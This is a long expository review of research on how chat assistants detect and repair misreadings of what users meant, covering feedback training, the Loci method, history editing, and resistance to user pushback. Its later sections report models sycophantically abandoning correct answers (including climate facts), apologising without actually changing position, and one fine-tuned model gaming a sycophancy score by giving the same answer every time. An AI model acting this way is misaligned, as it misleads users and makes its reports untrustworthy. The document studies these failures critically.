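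Adding negative reactions to the training data gave worse results. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because rejecting a selection discourages one option without showing which of the many others is right. Users can supply that information in words. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a small model to improve flawed answers, it fixed 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

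Silence was also unusually informative in the game. The judging model was told to count moving on as a positive sign, which was reasonable because a player could win only by getting every selection right. In ordinary chat, people often move on from a bad answer, so the same rule would reward misreadings that users didn't correct.

Results from ordinary chat are less clear. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M and trained three small models on 8,448 examples of positive feedback. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the original models had only been pretrained, so learning to answer people at all may account for much of the improvement.

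Rewarding praise is also risky. Liu and colleagues found that messages leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

The researchers therefore concentrated on negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini wrote two sets of new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, one from the request alone and one using the user's complaint as a guide. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and more detailed requests from WildBench.

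| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without and with the complaint | WildBench, without and with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53, then 6.68 | 28.7, then 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38, then 6.86 | 28.0, then 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87, then 5.86 | 49.0, then 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77, then 6.32 | 51.7, then 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already well specified, and that the training taught models to look for unspoken wishes instead of following instructions closely. The method also has a problem with misreadings, because it pairs the user's first message with an answer that uses information from the second. The lease conversation would teach a model to replace its original guess about Sam with the guess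 that Sam is a flatmate. It might be better to teach the model to ask.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest and that the evaluations are at fault. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed, as measured by an automatic check, from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. But in cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, another model, used as a judge, preferred that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

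The judging model was given the original request but not the feedback. A judge given only the lease question could easily rate a polished letter to the landlord above a correct one to the flatmate, as a human rater might. Training with such a judge would penalise successful repairs.

This probably explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Liu and colleagues compared new answers to the LMSYS requests, some written with the help of the complaint and some written from scratch. Those written with the complaint won only 19% of comparisons when the complaint wasn't shown during scoring, and 48% when it was, which is still no advantage. The automatic check in the 2026 paper also agreed poorly with human judgments on real conversations (0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, but those contained errors such as swapped names and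 reversed logic, not misreadings.

Developers also have to decide which corrections a model should learn from. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which was 47.9% of what they found. That filter sensibly removes the correction about vegan pasta, but it would also remove "No, I mean my flatmate", because another user's Sam may be a landlord. The flatmate correction doesn't show which Sam the next user means, but it is good evidence that the model should have asked.

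### Misreadings that nobody mentions

A model trained on users' reactions cannot learn from misreadings that draw no reaction, and these may be common. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found a failure in 62,557. Users visibly reacted in 12% of these, reacted to some problems but missed others in 9%, and gave no sign of trouble in 79%. One of the most frequent patterns was what they call the silent mismatch, in which a plausible reply serves a different goal from the user's and neither side remarks on it.

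The 79% exaggerates how often users keep quiet when they have a chance to object. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the figure was 50%. The labels are also uncertain. Agreement between Opus and GPT-5.4 was 0.84 when both worked from the same summary of each conversation, but fell to 0.62 when they worked from the conversations themselves.

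Newer models fail less often. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four models, including GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, silent assumptions fell from 15.8% of replies to 10.0%. They add that most of the remaining failures are still invisible, but no user saw these replies, so the test couldn't show whether people now speak up more.

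*We're running out of fuel* gives three reasons why a misunderstanding may go unrepaired: nobody notices it, it matters too little, or correcting it takes too much effort or causes too much embarrassment. The title comes from a case in which nobody noticed. In January 1990, the crew of Avianca Flight 52 told air traffic control in New York, "We're running out of fuel." The crew thought they had reported an emergency, but they had not used the standard words for one, so the controller replied "Okay" and did not give the plane priority. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed.

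In the tea example, by contrast, Clark noticed the mistake but decided it wasn't worth correcting. An assistant's user might do the same. Someone who wanted to know how much notice to give might find the answer in the landlord letter and leave without pointing out that the letter is addressed to the wrong person. Other users may doubt that explaining will help. In one exchange that the paper quotes, a person tells the chatbot Cleverbot that its lack of a family "might explain quite a bit". Cleverbot asks "Might?", and the person ignores the question and changes the subject.

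These reasons call for different responses from an assistant. The assistant can help a user who may not have noticed the mistake by stating its assumption. A user who has noticed but doesn't want to explain may still answer a question that needs only a one-word answer, such as "Is Sam your landlord or your flatmate?" When a mistake would be serious, the assistant should not treat "ok" as confirmation.

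## Finding the earlier misreading and correcting what followed from it

Suppose the assistant in the lease example discovers its misreading late. The user has mentioned moving out on 30 June, and the assistant has already written a letter to Sam and a moving checklist that includes asking Sam to return the deposit. The user then writes, "No, I mean my flatmate."

If the model only replaces the letter with a message to a flatmate, the checklist will still be wrong. The model has to reread the original question with Sam as the flatmate and change everything that depended on Sam being the landlord, while keeping what is still right, such as the date. This user named the problem, but if they had only said "No, that's no use", the model would also have to work out which of its readings was wrong.

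### Correcting a factual answer

*No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) introduced REPAIR-QA, the first large dataset of third-position repairs. It builds on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with clearer versions of each question and their answers. Crowd workers saw an ambiguous question and an answer to one version of it, were told that they had meant the other version, and wrote two different corrections. In one example, the user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, the system answers Elsa, and the user writes "no I mean the name of the younger sister." The system should now answer Anna. The dataset has 3,305 of these exchanges.

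Of 100 sampled corrections, 93 depended on the earlier conversation, for instance through a pronoun or an incomplete sentence, so a model usually has to combine the correction with the original question. To test this, the researchers had models write out in full the question that the user had meant. T5, a small model trained on the dataset, matched the reference wording exactly 30% of the time, and GPT-3, given ten examples, 26%. But exact matching understated how well GPT-3 did. When two of the researchers rated how well the rewritten questions avoided the misunderstanding, GPT-3 averaged 4.56 out of 5 and T5 averaged 3.53.

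GPT-3 did much worse when it had to answer. Balaraman and colleagues gave it the whole exchange, ending with the correction, and compared its answer with its answer to the rewritten question. This tests whether the model understood the correction, even if it doesn't know the right answer. The two answers matched in 11.7% of cases, or 31.9% when the prompt included ten examples of corrections.

The real success rate was probably somewhat higher, because "Ministry of Information" did not count as a match for "British Ministry of Information". Some mismatches may also have been unrelated to the correction, since a model can answer the same question differently when the wording changes. GPT-3 is a very old model, so these figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

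REPAIR-QA also covers only the simplest repairs. Every correction comes straight after the wrong answer, and nothing else in the conversation depends on that answer. The wrong answer comes from AmbigQA, so the model doesn't have to revise its own reasoning.

### Correcting a robot's choice

*Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) extended the idea to tasks that involve images. For its dataset, BlockWorld-Repairs, crowd workers told a simulated robot which of ten unmarked blocks to pick up and where to put it. The robot pointed to its choice, and if it was wrong, the worker corrected it with something like "the block to the right". The researchers collected 795 dialogues containing 1,264 corrections, about half to the block and half to the destination.

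Twenty-two people then took the robot's place, and the researchers compared them with three models on the same dialogues.

| | Right block from an instruction | Right block after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA, after training | 16% | 60% |
| Idefics2, after training | 21% | 43% |

Corrections helped the models more than they helped people, but the models had more room to improve and still performed worse than people afterward. The exception was choosing a destination, where GPT-4o came slightly closer than people did after a correction (an average of 2.6 blocks away, compared with 2.8).

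Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues also found that models may handle corrections badly after ordinary training. A model usually learns by predicting all the text in a conversation, which here included the robot's wrong choice. When the researchers instead trained models to predict only the final answer, with the earlier turns as context, accuracy after a correction to the choice of block rose from 26% to 47% for Idefics2 and from 44% to 54% for LLaVA.

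Most of the benefit seems to have come from concentrating the training on the answer, rather than from no longer training the models to repeat the mistake. When the researchers removed only the wrong choice from the training target and kept the user's turns, Idefics2 improved to 32% but LLaVA fell to 37%. Neither change clearly helped with destinations.

### Finding the misreading after a bare "no"

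Both datasets contain corrections that tell the model what the user meant. Morosini and colleagues consider what an assistant can do when the user rejects a proposal without explaining why. Their method, Loci (Localization Of Corrupted Inferences), estimates which of the assistant's earlier readings ruled out what the user wanted.

Each exchange has an intended constraint, which is what the user meant, and an applied constraint, which is what the assistant took the user to mean. In one example, a user says "Not before 6 p.m." when asked about departure times, and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. It has excluded the flight the user wants and will keep proposing unsuitable ones, even if it follows the user's other requirements perfectly.

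Suppose this assistant has recorded three constraints, which Morosini and colleagues call updates: the flight leaves before 6 p.m. (update 1), is direct (update 2), and costs less than £200 (update 3). Of the five flights, only flight A satisfies all three, so the assistant proposes it, and the user says no.

| Flight | Before 6 p.m. (update 1) | Direct (update 2) | Under £200 (update 3) | Combined weight |
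|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, because the user rejected it |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| C | No | Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| E | No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |

Loci works backwards from what the user might want. If the user wants flight B, update 1 must be wrong. If the user wants flight C, updates 1 and 3 must both be wrong, which is less likely. To put numbers on this, Loci gives each flight *x* a compatibility weight for each update *i*:

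- *ρ* if the flight satisfies the update
- (1 − *ρ*) × *q* if it does not

Here *ρ* is the update's assumed reliability, or how likely it is to be right before anyone has objected. The error weight *q* reflects how likely this particular mistake would be if the user wanted that flight and the assistant had misread them. With a reliability of 0.9 and an error weight of 1, the two possible weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying a flight's three weights gives its combined weight in the table. (If some flights were more popular than others, Loci could multiply by that too.)

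The combined weights add up to 0.252. Dividing each by this total gives *b*(*x*), the assistant's belief that the user wants flight *x*, which is about 0.32 for B, D and E and 0.04 for C. The corruption score of an update is the total belief in the flights that it excludes:

*c*ᵢ = Σ *b*(*x*), over every flight *x* that update *i* excludes

Update 1 excludes B, C and E, so its score is about 0.68. Update 2 excludes only D and scores 0.32, and update 3 excludes only C and scores 0.04. The scores add up to slightly more than 1 because there may have been more than one mistake.

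Loci then takes the update with the highest score and compares it with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the assistant keeps its readings and carries on. If the score is above the higher one, the assistant "masks" the update, dropping the constraint without asking. If the score is in between, it verifies the update with the user. For example, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, a score of 0.68 would lead the assistant to ask whether the user needs to leave before 6 p.m.

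If the user says no, the assistant corrects the misreading by dropping update 1 and keeps the other two requirements. It can then propose B or E, which are both direct and under £200. If the user says yes, D is the only flight left that could be right, so the score of update 2 rises to 1 and the assistant drops that constraint without asking another question.

### How well Loci finds and repairs mistakes

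Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a version of Twenty Questions, in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. They deliberately corrupted between 10% and 50% of the updates, so they knew which ones were wrong. At the highest error rate, Loci ranked a wrong update first in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for Counting, the best alternative. Counting assumes a single mistake and ranks each update by how many options would become possible again if the assistant dropped only that update. Choosing an update at random found a wrong one 54.9% of the time, since about half of them were wrong.

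Much of Loci's lead depended on knowing how often the assistant made mistakes. The researchers set the assumed reliability to 0.5, matching the true error rate. When it was set to 0.9, Loci's accuracy fell to 64.3%, barely better than Counting. At that setting, each extra update that an option fails to satisfy divides its weight by nine, so if the assistant has misread several answers, the right option is left with almost no weight. When only 10% of updates were wrong, the two methods were nearly tied at 50.9% and 50.0%.

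In a more realistic test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own questions and judged which options fitted each answer, so the mistakes were its own. The researchers added up the further questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant made before it found the right answer.

| Method | Average recovery cost |
|---|---|
| Restarting the conversation | 41.8 |
| Counting, always checking with the user | 21.0 |
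| Most recent update first, always checking | 20.2 |
| Loci, always checking | 12.0 |
| Loci, always dropping the suspected update | 11.1 |
| Loci, choosing whether to keep, check or drop | 8.1 |

The full version of Loci had a recovery cost 46–79% lower than the best alternative, depending on the category. Some of that reduction came from skipping unnecessary checks. When every method had to check each suspected update with the user, the reduction was 35–50%.

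These percentages make Loci look better than it is because the alternatives were weak. Each category had only 21 to 37 options. An assistant that ignored the conversation and named the remaining options in random order would make about 13 wrong guesses on average, which is better than every alternative in the table. The full version of Loci still makes over a third fewer wrong guesses than that. A test with 200 bird species and deliberate errors is more convincing, since random guessing would take about 99 attempts. Loci needed 20.5 interactions, compared with 23.8 for Counting.

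The researchers also gave Llama the questions, the answers and the options left after each one, and had it rank its own updates by how likely they were to be wrong. Recovery took 21.2 interactions on average with Llama's ranking, compared with 12.5 with Loci's. Llama's ranking worked about as well as checking the updates in random order, which took 21.9 interactions in the main experiment.

Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever led Llama to misjudge an answer also led it to overlook the mistake later. This is plausible, but they did not test whether a different model would have found Llama's mistakes more easily. Loci also relied on Llama's judgments about which options fitted each answer, and did much better with them. Llama may instead have been bad at weighing the evidence, in which case a stronger model might diagnose its own errors well.

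Loci also did well on travel-planning dialogues from MultiWOZ, again with deliberate errors. It ranked a wrong update first 75.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for Counting, and needed 2.6 interactions to recover, compared with 3.2 for restarting. But always dropping the suspected update took only 2.1. An assistant that drops a hotel's location by mistake can recover it with one question, so checking before dropping an update saves little. Checking makes more sense when the information would be hard to recover, such as a long account of the user's falling-out with Sam.

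### Where Loci would struggle

The models that held conversations in these tests were small, with about 8 billion parameters. It's unclear how much Loci would help a current assistant, which would make fewer mistakes and might be better at finding them.

Loci also needs a list of everything the user might want, which an airline can provide for its flights but nobody can provide for a phrase like "without upsetting Sam." Morosini and colleagues propose having a model generate possible intentions during the conversation, though they did not test this. The list would have to include intentions that contradict the assistant's current reading, since Loci can't identify a reading as the mistake if every candidate shares it. The list doesn't have to be very detailed, though. Several evening flights all conflict with "before 6 p.m." in the same way, so an assistant can discover that it misread the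 time before it knows which flight the user wants.

The method also assumes that the user's goal stays fixed, so it would treat a change of mind as a misreading. In the MultiWOZ test, the researchers cut each dialogue off before the user changed any requirement. But real users do change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned single-message tasks into conversations in which the user reveals, revises and sometimes redirects the request, and found substantial drops in performance across model families.

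Finally, the experiments assume that users answer every check correctly and reject only wrong proposals. Real users sometimes object to a good answer, and Lachenmaier and colleagues found that models sometimes abandon the answer when this happens.

### Restarting or deleting replies

Simpler remedies remove the misreading by deleting part of the conversation. Restarting, the most drastic of these, did badly in most of Morosini and colleagues' tests because the assistant lost everything the user had told it and could repeat its mistakes. When they repeated the free-form test with another small model, Qwen3-8B, restarting failed to recover 18 of 87 conversations within 100 interactions. It was competitive only for MultiWOZ, where users had stated requirements in two or three turns. But the restarted assistant retained only the information that its first guess was wrong. A person who starts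 a new chat can avoid the misreading by writing "my flatmate Sam", so restarting probably works better for real users than in these tests.

A less drastic option is to keep the user's messages and delete the model's replies, which is attractive because earlier evidence suggests that models rely too much on their first guesses. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tried this on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5 to judge the results. Deleting the replies lowered quality modestly. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping the full text. One reason is that the model didn't need the history to answer 36.4% of users' later messages.

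The researchers also looked for what they call context pollution, in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. In one conversation, a user received code for a data-visualisation method called UMAP, then asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model wrote t-SNE code but kept a setting that suited only UMAP, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote correct code. An automated labeller found context pollution in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. The most common kind was "intent override", in which the model follows its earlier reply despite the user's new instructions or attempt to correct it.

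When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, every case of the three most common kinds disappeared. This suggests that the content of the replies causes the problem, not just the length of the conversation. But this result was almost certain, because a model can't carry over a mistaken assumption that is no longer in the conversation.

Whether the model should delete its mistaken response when making a repair depends on what the user's correction refers to. "No, I mean my flatmate" makes sense next to the user's original question, so the model can safely delete the landlord letter. "The block to the right" makes sense only if the model still has a record of which block it wrongly chose. The model also needs its earlier draft to follow an instruction like "keep the second paragraph".

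A better system would delete only the earlier replies that make the model's later answers worse. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when a model benefits from seeing its earlier replies. Using it kept over 99% of the performance achieved with the full history, but cut the text by only 13%. They also trained it to predict which answer a judge would prefer, not to find misreadings.

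Li and colleagues found harmful replies by removing one reply at a time and scoring the result against a known answer, which isn't available in a live conversation. In two-thirds of the conversations where removing one reply helped, removing a different one instead would also have helped, so the harm often couldn't be traced to a single reply. They also looked inside one model for signals of which replies mattered, but none worked across all the tasks they examined.

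### Rewriting the history

A system can correct earlier text instead of deleting it. *ACR* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one component, called the router, to read the history and decide whether it needs editing, and another to make the edit. The model answering the user then receives only the edited version. Two of the six kinds of edit resemble repair. One rewrites a false statement in place, so that the model doesn't receive an error followed by a correction. The other rolls the conversation back to the last point before it went wrong.

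The researchers trained both the router and the editor on cases where editing had corrected a wrong answer and on cases better left alone. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the trained system answered 35.1% correctly. Accuracy fell to 21.3% without the trained router and 24.5% without the trained editor, so deciding when to intervene mattered at least as much as editing well.

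However, Shen and colleagues tested the system only on factual questions, with no users who could be misread. Its method of fixing false statements relies on a separate checker, which might catch a wrong date but can't determine who Sam is. Rolling back also discards everything after the misreading, so if the user mentioned the moving date after the assistant misread "Sam", the date would be lost. Loci can remove one reading and keep later ones, but only if the assistant has recorded them separately.

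### Training against contextual inertia

Developers can also train the model to stop sticking to its earlier replies, a tendency that *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls contextual inertia. In the paper's test of corrections, the user poses a complete maths problem with some wrong numbers and then fixes them one at a time ("No, actually X is 5"). The model has to revise its own answer, which REPAIR-QA doesn't require. This still isn't third-position repair, because the model understood the original message and the user is amending it.

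When GPT-4o labelled the causes of wrong final answers, it traced 70–90% of them to earlier replies. That share is probably inflated, because the researchers included only problems that the model usually solved when it received all the information at once, which would exclude many that were too hard for it. A more telling result is that a model's final answer resembled its previous reply just as closely when that reply was misleading as when it was sound.

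Chen and colleagues' remedy uses the model's own behaviour in a clean conversation as a guide. They first select conversations in which the model does worse than it would if it received the whole corrected request in one message. The model then writes several final replies to each conversation, and each reply earns a reward:

*R* = *R*ᵥ + *α* × *R*ₛ

*R*ᵥ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *R*ₛ, the "anchor", measures how likely the original model would be to write the same reply if given only the complete request, so the reward is higher for replies that read as though the earlier confusion had never happened. The small factor *α* keeps the anchor from outweighing correctness.

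The table shows how often four small models solved the maths problems after the user's corrections.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning, correctness only | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.3% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 69.4% | 52.2% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.4% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
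| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.5% | 51.9% | 36.8% | 62.0% | 64.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped, but nearly all of the gain on corrections came from rewarding correct final answers. The anchor added at most 2 points on corrections and made one model slightly worse. It helped more when users revealed a maths problem gradually, adding 4 to 8 points. Preference optimisation made all four models worse at handling corrections.

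The anchor may still be useful for ordinary requests, most of which have no automatic check for correctness. Chen and colleagues found that training with the anchor alone worked about as well as training with both rewards. To use it on the lease conversation, a developer would need the complete request, with "my flatmate Sam" written in, which the user's correction supplies.

The trained models' final answers also resembled misleading earlier replies less, while still resembling useful ones. This is close to what repair requires, although changing a number in a maths problem is easier than changing who Sam is. Most of the old working still applies with a new number, but if Sam turns out to be someone else, the model has to decide line by line what to keep.

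## Telling a user's correction from a user's mistake

The repair methods above mostly assume that the user is right to object. But users also object to correct answers, and a model that learns to accept every correction will abandon those answers. In the lease example, if the user writes, "No, I mean my flatmate," the assistant should accept the correction at once, because the user knows who they meant. But it should check a claim like "No, I stop owing rent the day I move out," because the user may be wrong about what they owe.

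*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) takes up an idea from research on human conversation, that people disagree about who is entitled to know something as well as what is true. Users have authority over what they meant, but not over whether an answer is correct.

Even users' authority over what they meant has limits. A user who writes "I told you Sam was my flatmate" may be right about Sam but wrong about having said so, and the assistant can accept the first point without confirming the second. Users also know many facts about their own lives, such as when they are moving out, that a model cannot check and usually has no reason to doubt.

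### Challenging answers to maths problems

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested what models do when a user questions an answer. They used 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones, such as one about rows that each contain −6 crayons. After each of five models answered, the researchers continued the conversation in three ways: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer included, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was realistic but not the answer to any solvable problem.

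At first, the models got 85–98% of the solvable problems right. The table shows what happened to those answers after the follow-ups, with ranges across the three models.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |
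| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | 62% at best |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their answers, including more than 70% of the wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also dropped between a third and nearly half of its right answers. Mistral's results depended heavily on the wording. It did best when the user named its answer. When the user suggested 36, it replaced 79% of its wrong answers with new wrong ones.

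The exact size of these losses is uncertain. Lachenmaier and colleagues also report that overall accuracy on solvable problems fell to 37% for DeepSeek and 40% for Mistral. These figures conflict with the retention rates, since the correct answers each model kept would alone give it about 60% accuracy.

On solvable problems, Claude was as steady as GPT-4o and corrected a larger share of its own mistakes. But it got only about 50 problems wrong, so the 12–24% it corrected amounts to six to twelve answers. On unsolvable problems, it was easily swayed. It gave the answer 36 in 1,127 of 2,600 cases when the user suggested it, compared with about five or six after the other follow-ups. The paper's title calls Claude a "second-guesser", which is fair for the unsolvable problems but not for the solvable ones.

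An unsolvable problem often lacks a detail that only the user can supply, so "Shouldn't it be 36?" might be a hint about what the user had in mind. But the model would do better to say what would have to be true for the answer to be 36 than simply to agree.

The study is only partly relevant to repair because none of its follow-ups corrects a misreading. It tests whether a model will reconsider its answer after a vague sign of trouble, but not whether it would accept a correction such as "I meant the pencils, not the crayons." A model could easily respond to one and not the other. GPT-4o rarely changed its answers in this study, but it made good use of explicit corrections when choosing blocks for a simulated robot.

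### When a challenge helps

"Are you sure?" contains no information about the problem, but it can still help if it leads the model to check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple formula for the net effect. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by:

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

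Asking a model "Are you sure?" improves its accuracy only if its starting accuracy *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and *k* is the share of its right answers that it abandons. The DeepSeek model started at 95%. When challenged, it corrected two-thirds of its mistakes, which added about 3 percentage points, but abandoned about 43% of its right answers, which subtracted about 41. At those rates, the challenge would have helped only if the model's starting accuracy had been below about 60%.

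Lee also found that the result depends on how much the model can write before answering again. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (about 70 words), it corrected 12% of its mistakes, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change small enough to be chance. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, although it also abandoned more right answers (14%, up from 8%). *Not One Belief* (2026), by contrast, found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones.

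These experiments challenge the model's answers whether they are right or wrong, but real users presumably object more often to wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and users object to 40% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. About half of all objections would then be to wrong answers. An objection is therefore a good reason for the model to check its answer before deciding whether to change it.

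### Newer models under pressure

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how reliably AI models answer questions about climate change. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave in, and some ended up denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

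About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This is more worrying than the total, because disagreement alone gives a model no evidence, whereas fabricated evidence may be hard to tell from real evidence without access to sources. A fall of 31 to 35 points still means that the models kept most of their correct answers. The test challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would have had a perfect score.

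Alnasser and colleagues had 14 models answer questions, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this." The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, abandoned it in 15%, and softened it in most of the rest. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

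They also found that models often apologise without changing their position. A third of replies contained an apology, and 59% of those replies kept the original claim. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may think the assistant has corrected itself when it has only repeated the claim.

Results vary between studies partly because of how the user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 240 moral scenarios. As a control, they also asked each model again without objecting, which Lachenmaier and colleagues did not do. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. Doubt affected Claude Haiku 4.5 more than an opposing opinion did (22 points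 against 13). Neither kind of objection affected Opus 5's verdicts.

The scenarios come with consensus labels, but the researchers did not treat these as right answers, so they counted changes of verdict rather than mistakes. Even so, the results show that a model's response to "Are you sure?" is a poor predictor of its response to "I think it's 36."

### Training models to change their minds for good reasons

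Training models to stand firm when users push back can also make them reject good corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a simulated user tentatively offer the right answer. Models fine-tuned to resist pressure accepted it only 27–47% of the time. Models trained with the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, accepted it 65–80% of the time and still resisted false suggestions well.

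A more direct approach is to train on both kinds of case. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared training models only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, or to do whichever was appropriate. Resist-only training cut the loss of accuracy after "Are you sure?" to 0.4%, but those models did badly when they were wrong and the other party was right. Balanced training gave the best overall results, and the largest model trained this way became very slightly more accurate after being challenged.

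Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that the balance is harder to achieve than this suggests. They used preference optimisation to teach four small models to keep right answers when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, to correct wrong answers when given a reference note, or to do both. The table shows the percentage-point change for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of fact-checking questions.

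| Training | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected, given a note | Wrong answers corrected, given the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training on both reduced unjustified changes here without losing justified ones. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, joint training did not improve both abilities. Before any training, all four models were less likely to correct themselves when the same evidence was presented as the user's opinion, which disadvantages users who explain a mistake in their own words.

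Joint training could also teach a model to trust anything that looks like a reference, because in Ma and colleagues' data, the notes support the right answer and the messages that apply pressure contain no evidence. The fabricated evidence in the climate study would mislead such a model. Training data should therefore also include bad evidence.

A reward can make the distinction explicit. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) trains a model to play a student with a misconception, who should change an answer only when a teacher addresses that misconception. After well-aimed feedback, the model earns 1 for reaching the right answer and −1 for failing to. After generic or misdirected feedback, it earns −0.5 for reaching the right answer and 0.5 for not reaching it. An assistant would need a different reward after generic or misdirected feedback, one that penalised abandoning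 a right answer but not finding a real mistake after a vague "Are you sure?"

Any such training needs a measure of accuracy as well as firmness. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), one version of a model ended up giving the same answer every time. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, but its sycophancy score improved under one prompt because its answer never changed.

Corrections of meaning, such as "No, I mean my flatmate", are assertions without evidence, much like the pressure that these methods teach models to resist. Ma and colleagues' data contain no corrections of this kind, so a model trained only on such data might learn to ask for proof of what the user meant. Developers could prevent this by adding conversations in which the user corrects a misreading and rewarding the model for accepting the correction immediately.

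### A message that is partly right

Real messages often contain both a correction and a mistake. Suppose the user responds to the landlord letter with, "No, I mean my flatmate. Sam's staying on, so I stop owing rent the day I move out." The assistant should judge the parts separately, accepting the first sentence and rejecting the conclusion of the second.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) uses a similar step when training models on users' feedback. It splits a message into components and checks each against the original task. If every good answer must satisfy a component, the model should learn it as a general rule. If only some good answers must satisfy it, the model should learn it as a refinement for particular cases. Otherwise, the model shouldn't learn it. "My flatmate" would be a refinement, and the model should learn nothing from the claim about rent.

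During the conversation itself, what matters is who can settle each part.

| Part of the message | Who or what can settle it | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| "I mean my flatmate" | The user | Accepts it and redoes whatever depended on the misreading |
| "Sam's staying on" | The user, in practice | Accepts it unless something else in the conversation contradicts it |
| "I stop owing rent the day I move out" | The lease and the law | Disagrees plainly and explains why |

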